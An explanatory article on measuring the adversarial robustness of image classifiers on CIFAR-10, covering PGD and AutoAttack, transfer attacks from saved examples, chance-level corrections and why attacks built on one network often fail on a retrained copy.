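# How much of a classifier's apparent adversarial robustness comes from chance, retraining and the defense itself

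## How accuracy under attack is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels its training pictures well. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a change too slight for a person to notice can make such a network mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as an input designed specifically to make a machine learning system err.

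A defense is any change to a classifier, or to its training, that is meant to make it harder to fool. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but Carlini and colleagues observe that most fail soon after publication, largely because they are hard to evaluate. A defended classifier usually keeps some accuracy on adversarial inputs, but the defense may not account for all of it. Some may come from lucky guesses, and some from the defended model having different weights from the model the attacker used to build the examples. Separating these sources requires attention to how the accuracy was measured.

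Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes of equal size, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers train classifiers on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000.

### Budgets and the worst case

An attacker without limits could replace a photograph of a frog with one of a truck, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The usual norm for images is $\ell_\infty$, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning that each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. A change this small is not supposed to alter what the picture shows.

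An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose, such as "truck" for a frog. Any wrong label lowers accuracy, so an attack that aims for "truck" and gets "deer" still lowers it, even though the attack missed its target. Targeted attacks are harder in principle, but Carlini and colleagues note that trying every wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attempt.

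Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked test inputs that a model still labels correctly. It depends on the attack as well as on the model. What a defender would really like to know is the lowest value that any attack within the budget could force. For a classifier $f$, test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a budget $\varepsilon$, this worst-case accuracy is

$$
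A_{\text{worst}}(f,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].
$$

The bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Taking the minimum over $\delta$ means that each input is scored under its most damaging perturbation, so an input counts toward accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation.

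In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use the same definition and point out that computing worst-case accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks. In practice, researchers run an attack that finds only some of the harmful perturbations, so the accuracy they measure is an upper bound. If a model scores 45% under some attack, its worst-case accuracy is 45% or lower, and a weak attack will make any model look more robust than it is.

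### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test networks and to train them. It relies on the loss $L$, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights $\theta$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture:

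1. Start from a random picture within the budget around the original $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever a value now lies outside the budget, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
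5. Repeat from the second step, a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $x^t$ for the picture after $t$ steps,

$$
x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).
$$

(The loss climbs, so the name looks wrong. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, with seven steps in training and up to twenty in testing. A pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the edge of its range in four steps, which leaves the rest for changes of direction. Their defense, adversarial training, generates PGD examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The table compares their larger network with and without it. The one-step attack in the third column uses the whole budget in a single step.

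| Network | Clean pictures | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The undefended network appears moderately robust until the attack runs for a few more steps. The defended network's accuracy falls by another four percentage points when the attack goes from seven steps to twenty, with the same weights and perturbation budget.

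### The best results so far

To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one is a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input, and one uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. If another attack later reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists the lower figure in a separate column.

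In April 2026, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at budget 8/255 had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean pictures. The model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% under attack, and an ordinary undefended network came last with 0.0%.

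Some papers report higher numbers. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a filtering operation to the 73.71% model and reported 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust model. But the leaderboard also lists a result of 73.10% under an attack adapted to the added operation, slightly below the original model. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). The April 2026 leaderboard does not include their model, so this remains their own measurement. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled, or at least submissions have. Bunzel counted 98 defended models for this setting, none of them published after 2024.

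The realistic ceiling for these figures is probably near 90% rather than 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* includes a small study with human judges, which suggests that the original label no longer fits roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures. If so, a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these small pictures show.

### White-box, transfer and adaptive attacks

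All the figures in the table above come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows all of the target model's weights and computes gradients through that model. Security researchers generally insist on this assumption because a defense that depends on keeping its design secret fails once the design leaks.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a source model and applies them unchanged to a different target model. Many still fool the target, because separately trained networks tend to make related mistakes. Since the attacker doesn't need the target's gradients, transfer attacks are a useful check on defenses that distort those gradients. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the evaluators added adversarial examples from the model it was based on. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box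 attacks, which do use the target's gradients, and Carlini and colleagues treat any exception as a sign that something is wrong with the white-box attack.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense under test, which takes more than knowing the model's weights. For example, if a defense rounds off pixel values before classifying, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD stalls even when the attacker knows every weight. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive evaluation the most important part of any paper that proposes a defense, and many defenses that passed standard tests have failed adaptive ones.

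### Reusing saved examples

Another way to test a defense takes much less computation. An evaluator runs PGD once against an undefended classifier over the whole test set, saves the altered pictures, then runs the defended model on them and compares the two models' accuracies.

Reusing saved adversarial examples saves a lot of computation. A twenty-step attack on 10,000 test pictures needs 200,000 gradient computations, so a white-box evaluation of ten defenses needs two million. With saved examples, the attacker computes the 200,000 gradients once, and each further defense needs only 10,000 ordinary classifications. The comparison also looks fair because every defense receives the same inputs, rather than an attack that may be better tuned for some defenses than for others. Saved examples also work for defenses with rounding steps or random components, which are hard to attack directly and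 which Croce and colleagues keep off their leaderboard for that reason.

In the previous section's terms, this is a transfer attack with the undefended model as source and the defended model as target. It is a reasonable test when used alongside others, and Carlini and colleagues suggest the undefended baseline as a source model for transfer tests. They object to using it as the only test, because an attacker who builds examples on the undefended model acts as if the defense did not exist. In their view, surviving such an attacker is a bare minimum and does not show that the defense would survive stronger ones.

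Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which network the attack examples are built on. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained network with examples from several sources, each made with seven PGD steps. The network's accuracy was 50.0% on examples built on the network itself, 64.2% on examples from a second adversarially trained copy, and 86.0% on examples from an undefended copy, just below its 87.3% on clean pictures. Anyone who saw only the 86.0% figure would conclude that the defense had nearly solved the problem.

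The saved set also makes it harder to tell what the defense contributed, because the defended model can differ from the source model in its weights as well as in having the defense. If the defense is a filter in front of the unchanged source model, the comparison isolates the filter's effect. But many defenses require retraining the network, which would change the weights even if the defense itself did nothing. PGD fitted the saved perturbations to the source model's weights, so a retrained model may label some of those pictures correctly just because its weights are different.

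Recovered accuracy is the defended model's accuracy on a set of adversarial examples minus the undefended source model's accuracy on the same set. If the source model scores 2% on the saved set and the defended model scores 45%, the recovered accuracy is 43 points. A source score that low is not unusual. The attacks in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reduced an undefended network's accuracy from above 98% to a few percent.

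The white-box results in the table, 45.8% and 3.5%, differ by almost the same amount but measure something else. The attacker built fresh examples for each network, so neither had the advantage of facing perturbations fitted to another network's weights. On a saved set, only the defended model has that advantage. Its size has to be measured by experiment and can be small. In the trials of Mądry and colleagues, two undefended networks of the same architecture shared nearly all their adversarial examples.

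### Training seeds

The experiment requires a model that differs from the source model in its weights and in nothing else. Such models are easy to make, because training a network involves chance at several points. The training seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it controls

- the initial weights, which are random before training begins;
- the order in which the training pictures arrive;
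- the random alterations, known as augmentation, that the training procedure applies to the pictures. Mądry and colleagues, for example, used random crops and flips.

In adversarial training, the random seed usually also determines the random starting points of PGD. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds typically end with quite different weights but nearly the same accuracy on clean pictures, though their accuracy under attack may differ more. In an extreme case, a fast form of adversarial training in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) collapses in about half of its runs.

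Attacks also have seeds, since PGD starts from a random point. Rerunning an attack on a fixed model with a new seed measures how much the attack's results vary, but not the effect of retraining. The training seed is the one that matters for the 43 points. A "second seed" is an undefended model trained with the source model's recipe but a different training seed. Its weights are new, so its accuracy on the saved set shows how much retraining achieves by itself.

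## What random guessing scores under attack

Chance level is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores its input. For $K$ equally frequent classes it is $1/K$, so 10% on CIFAR-10. A classifier under attack can score below chance. The undefended network on the RobustBench leaderboard, for example, scores 0.0%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues found that a one-step attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

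Scoring reliably below chance takes information, and the attacker has it. The attacker knows the true label and steers the model away from it, which works only because the model responds to the picture. Suppose instead that a classifier gives label $k$ with probability $q_k$ whatever the picture shows. If each class makes up $1/K$ of the data, its accuracy is

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\,q_k=\frac{1}{K}.
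$$

The perturbation does not appear in this sum, so the attacker cannot lower the result. A rise in accuracy from 0% to 10% on ten classes therefore requires no information about the image. A defense would achieve the same rise if it damaged the network so badly that its output no longer depended on the image.

### Three kinds of random classifier

People use "random classifier" for at least three different things, and an attacker can do different things to each.

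A constant classifier gives every picture the same label, so its accuracy stays at $1/K$ at any perturbation budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) mentions in a footnote that such a classifier is clearly robust but not accurate. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Yu and colleagues give an example in which it beats the best ordinary classifier under attack. They divide a line segment into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, with two labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can push any point into a neighboring stripe, so the classifier that labels every original point correctly gets every attacked point wrong. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. Training can also produce constant classifiers by accident.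 When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting one class for everything, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

The second kind of guesser draws a new label at random each time it receives an input. It also scores $1/K$ on a single try, but an attacker who may submit the same picture repeatedly needs only one wrong answer. The probability that the guesser is right $n$ times in a row is $K^{-n}$, which is 0.1% for ten classes and three tries. AutoAttack's four attacks would give it at least four draws, and with four it would be right every time on about one picture in 10,000.

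Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, apply this calculation to real randomized defenses. If a defense labels an input correctly with probability $p$, it survives $N$ independent tries with probability $p^N$. They tested a defense that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy fell as the attacker kept resubmitting the same input, but did not fall when the noise was fixed in advance. The probability $p^N$ has to be calculated separately for each input. A defense with 45% accuracy may always be right on 45% of the inputs and always wrong on the rest, in which case retrying doesn't lower its accuracy. If it is right with probability 0.45 on every input, three tries lower its accuracy to 9.1%.

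The third kind is an untrained network, whose weights are random but stay fixed once drawn. It gives each picture a definite answer and repeats that answer every time. Its clean accuracy is close to chance: Ye, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-inspired Reverse Adversarial Examples*, measured 10.57% on MNIST and 10.31% on CIFAR-10 for an untrained LeNet, a small image classifier. But the answers still depend on the pictures. By adjusting only the inputs, and leaving the random weights alone, Ye and colleagues raised these scores to 87.27% and 53.38%. They pushed the pictures toward the correct label, and an attacker could push the other way. (They do not give the size of the changes in this test, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do within 8/255.)

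There is better evidence that small changes are enough to fool an untrained network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient-based procedure finds adversarial examples for fully connected networks with random weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) found that the distance from an input of $n$ numbers to the nearest point where the label changes shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, relative to the size of the input. They also compared random and trained networks on two-class versions of the standard datasets. The distances were similar on MNIST, but training on CIFAR-10 shortened them by a factor of about three, so the untrained network was harder to fool there but far from immune.

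An untrained network's design affects how it spreads its guesses across labels. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) ran pictures of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. One design usually gave each label to about half the pictures. Another, with a different activation function and method of pooling neighboring values, most often gave nearly all of them the same label. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) adds that the position of the normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network, can determine which pattern occurs. An untrained network may therefore behave almost like a constant classifier, in which case a small perturbation would presumably seldom change its answer.

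The table gives the scores to expect on ten equal classes.

| Classifier | Saved examples, one pass | Same examples, right three times in a row | White-box attack, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fresh random draw | about 10% | about 0.1% | about 10% |
| Untrained network, fixed weights | 10% on average over random weights | the same as on one pass | can fall below 10% |

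The untrained network averages 10% accuracy because its random weights treat all ten labels alike, so each label is equally likely to come out on top for any picture chosen beforehand. A single pass over a saved set of pictures therefore cannot distinguish the three classifiers. The labels are no longer equally likely if the attacker sees the weights before choosing the picture.

### Unequal classes and selected inputs

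The $1/K$ baseline applies only if the classes are equally frequent. If one of two classes makes up 90% of the data, always naming that class scores 90%, and no attack can reduce it. Tossing a coin scores 50%, and guessing each class as often as it occurs scores $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$. The relevant baseline is usually 90%, because a defended model can reach it by always naming the common class.

A larger budget can make that answer more attractive. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) analyzes two classes whose points follow bell-shaped distributions. The best classifier against an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ is the one that would be best without an attacker if the classes were more unequal in size. The measure of imbalance grows by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|)$, where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the mean vector that separates the classes. A budget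 half that length doubles this measure. With equal classes the measure is zero, so the best classifier doesn't change.

One remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each class and average the results. Any constant classifier then scores $1/K$ again, since it gets one class entirely right and the others entirely wrong.

Selecting the test inputs also changes the baseline. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count an adversarial example only if the model labeled the original picture correctly, while others do not require this. If an evaluator keeps only the pictures that the tested model first labeled correctly, a constant "frog" classifier is tested only on frogs and scores 100% under attack. A guesser that picks a new random label each time scores 10% on the pictures it first got right, because each guess is independent of the last. An untrained network starts at 100%, and its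 score drops with each picture whose label the attacker manages to change.

The selected score is a survival rate. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures that the model labels correctly both before and after the attack. For the constant classifier, that share is $100\%\times10\%=10\%$, which matches chance. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues labeled 87.3% of pictures correctly before the attack and 45.8% after it, so its survival rate is at most $45.8/87.3$, or about 52%. Comparing that 52% with a chance level of 10% would be a mistake, because the constant classifier's survival rate is 100%.

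If the evaluator instead keeps only the examples that the source model classified correctly, the effect is usually smaller. The source model may get more trucks right than cats, so the selected set contains slightly more trucks. Always answering "truck" then scores slightly above 10%, while guessing uniformly at random still scores 10%.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a defended model labels 45% of the attacked pictures correctly on ten equal classes. How much of that could be luck? Examiners face the same problem with multiple-choice tests, and the usual correction works here too. Assume that the model recognizes a share $p$ of the pictures and picks evenly among all $K$ labels for the rest. Its accuracy is then

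$$
A=p+\frac{1-p}{K},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
p=\frac{A-1/K}{1-1/K}.
$$

With $A=0.45$ and $K=10$, $p=0.35/0.90$, so the model recognizes 38.9% of the pictures. It guesses on the other 61.1% and is right on a tenth of them, so guessing adds 6.1 points to its accuracy. Guessing would add 10 points, the full chance level, only if the model guessed on every picture.

The same figure follows from the error rate, which is 55%. If the model guesses evenly, those errors divide equally among the nine wrong labels, at 6.1 points each, and the true label should get as many guesses as each wrong one.

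The correction matters most when accuracy is low or there are few classes. It removes only 2.9 points from the 73.71% scored by the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a recognized share of 59.6% with 100 classes, 55.6% with ten and 20% with two.

If a defense draws fresh randomness on each run, an evaluator can check the estimate by testing each picture more than once. If the 45% consists of 38.9% recognized pictures and 6.1 points of fresh guesses, requiring two correct answers in a row should leave 39.5%, and requiring three should leave just under 39%. A deterministic model repeats its lucky answers, so its estimate depends entirely on the assumption about guessing.

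### Are the wrong answers evenly spread?

That assumption is doubtful under attack. For the undefended network, which has 3.5% accuracy, the formula gives an impossible recognized share of −7.2%. The attacker has steered that network away from the true label on the pictures it gets wrong, so it isn't guessing. The same may be partly true of a defended model under a weaker attack.

If the model guesses the true label with probability $g$ on a picture it doesn't recognize, its accuracy is $A=p+(1-p)g$, where $g$ can differ from $1/K$. The table keeps $A$ at 45%.

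| Answers on unrecognized pictures | $g$ | Recognized share $p$ | Points from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never the true label | 0 | 45.0% | 0 |
| Even guess among all ten labels | 1/10 | 38.9% | 6.1 |
| Even guess among five, including the true one | 1/5 | 31.3% | 13.8 |
| Even guess among three, including the true one | 1/3 | 17.5% | 27.5 |

Targeted attacks push results toward the first row. If the attacker aims every picture at "truck" and succeeds, all the errors land on that label and the true label is never picked by chance. Some of this effect may survive transfer to another model. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) suggests that perturbations transfer because they carry information about the class the attacker aimed at. But the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that untargeted examples transfer much better than targeted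 ones, at least on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A second model therefore often doesn't predict the chosen label, and its errors may instead fall on classes it already tends to confuse with the true one.

Classes that are easily confused move a classifier toward the lower rows. A model may detect that an attacked picture shows a four-legged animal but fail to distinguish between cat, dog and deer. It will be right more often than one time in ten because it has used the picture to rule out ships and trucks. Whether to call that luck is partly a matter of definition, but a classifier that ignores its input would not behave this way.

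An evaluator can test the assumption of even guessing by counting how often the model gives each label for each true class. With 1,000 pictures per class and 55% errors, even guessing would put about 61 pictures in each of the nine wrong labels. If the model labels 300 of the cats as dogs, the assumption is false. An even count would not prove it true, because an attacker could rule out the true label and still leave the wrong answers evenly spread.

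### Subtracting, rescaling and leaving chance aside

Subtracting $1/K$ is safer because it requires no assumption about the errors. The difference, 35 points in the example, is how far the score lies above that of a classifier that ignores the picture. Subtraction suits a single pass over a balanced test set, and it also suits recovered accuracy. If the source model scores 2% and the defended model 45%, a constant classifier would have recovered 8 of the 43 points.

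Rescaling, which gives the 38.9%, is useful for comparing scores across datasets with different numbers of classes, or for estimating how many pictures a model recognizes. It is valid only if the model's guesses are spread roughly evenly across the classes. If the counts of wrong labels show that they aren't, a range of values for $g$ reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected figure.

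In a white-box test, chance is a poor reference for what an undefended model would score, because a competent attack takes such a model to nearly zero. A defended model at 8% does better than that and worse than a constant answer, although the constant answer is useless on clean pictures. (With a budget large enough to turn every picture gray, $1/K$ becomes the most any classifier can score.)

Chance level is also the wrong baseline for a retrained defended model tested on saved examples. An undefended network with new weights might score 5% or 40% on them, and that score can't be calculated from $K$.

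## Why an attack on one model often fails on a retrained copy

A retrained network's accuracy on saved adversarial examples depends on how much it shares the source model's weaknesses and on the attack that produced the examples. A few lines of algebra show the mechanism for linear classifiers.

### A linear illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A linear classifier with two labels computes $w\cdot x+b$ from an input $x$ and chooses the label by the sign of the result. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the result is zero. If the weight vector $w$ has length 1, the absolute value of the result is the input's distance from the boundary. Distance here means straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance, which is easier to work with than $\ell_\infty$ distance.

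The shortest route across the source model's boundary runs along its weight vector $w_s$. A step of size $e$ in that direction brings the input $e$ closer to the boundary. The target model has a different weight vector $w_t$, also of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is $r=w_s\cdot w_t$. The same step brings the input closer to the target's boundary by only

$$
e\,(w_s\cdot w_t)=e\,r.
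$$

Suppose $r=0.3$ and the input lies 0.5 from each model's boundary. An attack on the source needs a step of $e=0.5$. The transferred attack needs a step of $0.5/0.3=1.67$ to fool the target, more than three times as long. With a budget of 1, the attacker fools the source but not the target, even though a direct attack on the target would also need a step of only 0.5.

A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance for vectors of this kind. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. A random step would have to be about 28 units long to cover the same 0.5. Two classifiers with a cosine of 0.3 therefore have a good deal in common, but an attack transferred from one to the other can still fail.

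The $\ell_\infty$ budget works similarly. It limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker shifts every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the source's weight for it. The effect on the target depends on how often its weights have the same signs. If all weights are equally large and 65% of the signs agree, then 65% of the shifts push the picture toward the target's boundary and 35% push it away, so the net push is 30% as large as that of a direct attack.

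An attacker who doesn't know the target's weights can do better by training several source models and stepping along the average of their weight vectors. Let there be $n$ sources, and let every pair of models, including each source with the target, have cosine $r$. The sum of the source vectors has squared length $n+n(n-1)r$, and its product with $w_t$ is $nr$. The cosine between the average and the target is therefore

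$$
\frac{nr}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)r}}=r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}.
$$

For $n=10$ and $r=0.3$ this is 0.49, so a budget of about 1.0 suffices where a single source needed 1.67.

Averaging helps because each weight vector has a component that all the models share, of length $\sqrt r$, and a private component at right angles to it, of length $\sqrt{1-r}$. The average keeps the shared component, while the private ones mostly cancel. But the attacker can't learn the target's private component from the source models, however many there are, so the cosine can't rise above $\sqrt{0.3}=0.55$. The transferred attack therefore needs a budget of at least 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a direct attack.

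Unlike a linear model's gradient, a neural network's gradient changes direction as the picture changes, and PGD recomputes the source's gradient at every step, so no single $r$ describes a pair of networks. Transfer still depends on how well the gradients agree and on how far past the source's boundary the attack goes. An attack that stops just past that boundary may not cross the target's boundary if the two lie at different angles.

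### What separately trained networks share

Mądry and colleagues trained the same undefended MNIST network twice from different initial weights and measured the angles between the two networks' loss gradients for the same test pictures. The gradients were somewhat correlated, while a baseline of random pairs of different pictures within one network showed no correlation. The researchers also tracked the loss along the straight line from a clean picture to its adversarial version. The loss in the copy tended to start rising soon after it did in the source.

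Their CIFAR-10 results show how much accuracy this leaves. The attack in the table is PGD with seven steps and a budget of 8/255. For the last column, the attacker built the examples on a separately initialized network of the same size, trained the same way.

| Network | White-box PGD | PGD transferred from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, undefended | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Larger, undefended | 4.1% | 0.0% |
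| Smaller, adversarially trained | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| Larger, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 64.2% |

When the attack used examples built on a retrained copy instead of the network itself, accuracy was about five points higher for the smaller undefended network and no higher for the larger. The larger network's 0.0% accuracy is odd, because it means the copy's examples did more damage than examples built on the network itself. Carlini and colleagues would suspect that the white-box attack was too weak and perhaps needed more steps. Either way, retraining alone gave undefended networks almost no protection, while it added 11 to 14 points for adversarially trained networks. Each entry comes from one pair of networks, and other seeds could give somewhat different figures.

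Mądry and colleagues chose copies of the same design because they expected attacks to transfer best between them. A model retrained with a second seed also has the same design, so it will often score low on a saved set of attacks. The exceptions have to do with where the shared directions come from.

Some of the weaknesses that models share come from the data. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Without using any source model, they then moved each digit toward the other class, by an $\ell_2$ distance of 4, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a fully connected neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network, the type that most image classifiers use, fell from 99.9% to 76%.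 Any accurate classifier has to respond to the difference between the classes, so moving the digits along that difference should hurt all of them to some degree.

They also counted how many different directions work. An attacker with budget to spare doesn't have to take the best direction. If the input lies a distance $d$ from the boundary and the budget is $e$, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha=d/e$ will reach it, as long as the boundary is roughly flat. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of such directions, all at right angles to one another, is

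$$
k=\min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right\rfloor,\ \text{number of input values}\right\}.
$$

In the invented example, a budget of 1.67 and a distance of 0.5 give $\alpha=0.3$ and 11 such directions. The more directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

On MNIST, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, a search found an average of 44.28 directions per input that fooled a fully connected source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the search found only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. In both pairs, the source and target differed in architecture as well as in weights, so the results are better evidence about transfer in general than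 about the effect of changing the seed.

The budget of 5 was also large. In a related experiment, Tramèr and colleagues found that a picture had to move an average of 1.64 in the attack direction to cross the source's boundary. Along the same line, the source's and target's boundaries were 0.32 apart when the target was undefended and 0.63 apart when it was adversarially trained. Even with the larger gap, the total was $1.64+0.63=2.27$, less than half of 5, so most perturbations overshot both boundaries. With a budget of 2, many perturbations could have crossed the source's boundary but not the target's, and the adversarially trained model would have appeared much more robust.

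Two models can also be easy to fool without sharing a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels at the center of each digit so that their product was negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic classifier came to depend on this product, while a linear classifier, which can't use it, continued to rely on the shape of the digit. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model and changing the two center pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack fooled the other model. Before the alteration, more than 60% of the adversarial examples had transferred between the two. The example is artificial and compares two types of model rather than one model trained with two seeds, but it shows that vulnerable models aren't always vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples.

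### The same models under different attacks

Transfer depends on the attack as well as on the source and target models, so a single measurement per budget isn't enough to score a second seed. In the results of Mądry and colleagues, the smaller undefended network kept 32.9% accuracy on one-step examples from its copy but 6.6% on PGD examples from the same copy.

An attack that is stronger against the model it was built on can be weaker against a retrained copy. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with a different loss, which compares the score of the correct label with the highest score of any wrong label. When they attacked their larger adversarially trained network directly, 30 steps with this loss reduced its accuracy to 46.8%, while seven steps of ordinary PGD reduced it to 50.0%. When they built the examples on a separately trained copy instead, the network kept 78.7% accuracy under the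 alternative loss and 64.2% under ordinary PGD.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and designed an attack not to transfer. He trained a ResNet18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 as the source, plus ten more ResNet18s from new random initial weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the source's loss for the class the attacker wants. Nakkiran's attack lowers that loss and, at the same time, the average loss of the ten other networks for the correct class:

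$$
L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).
$$

Here $f$ is the source and $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are the other networks. A low total means the source gives the wrong label while the others still give the right one. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a freshly trained ResNet18, not used to build them, and counted how often it gave the attacker's chosen label. The attacks took ten steps, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 2.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

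| Attack | Success on the source | Success on a new ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% |

An evaluator who tested only the source network would see no important difference between the attacks. On the new network, accuracy on the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ examples was at most 47.9%, because every picture given the attacker's label is misclassified. It was probably lower, since some pictures will have received a different wrong label. The new network gave Nakkiran's own examples the attacker's label less than 2% of the time, and he describes them as not adversarial for new classifiers, so accuracy on them was probably close to accuracy on clean pictures.

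The linear example helps explain how the source can remain so easy to fool. An attacker who steps only along the source's private part moves the input by $\sqrt{0.7}=0.84$ of the step's length toward the source's boundary, and not at all toward the target's. To cover a distance of 0.5 while avoiding transfer, the step has to be 0.60 long instead of 0.50. This extra fifth makes little difference to an attacker whose budget is well above 0.60.

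The next table extends the invented example to a whole test set. It assumes a budget of 1, a cosine of 0.3 between any two models, and inputs whose distances from each boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model still classifies an input correctly only if the attack moves the input toward that model's boundary by less than its distance from it.

| Direction of the attack | Source model's accuracy | Second seed's accuracy |
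|---|---|---|
| The source's weight vector | 0% | 70% |
| The average of ten models, including the source | 39% | 51% |
| The source's private part only | 16% | 100% |

The source, the second seed and the budget are the same in every row, and a direct attack on the second seed would reduce its score to 0%. Its score on a saved set depends as much on the attack as on the two models. A score of 70% on one saved set can't be assumed for another, even when both were made from the same source model.

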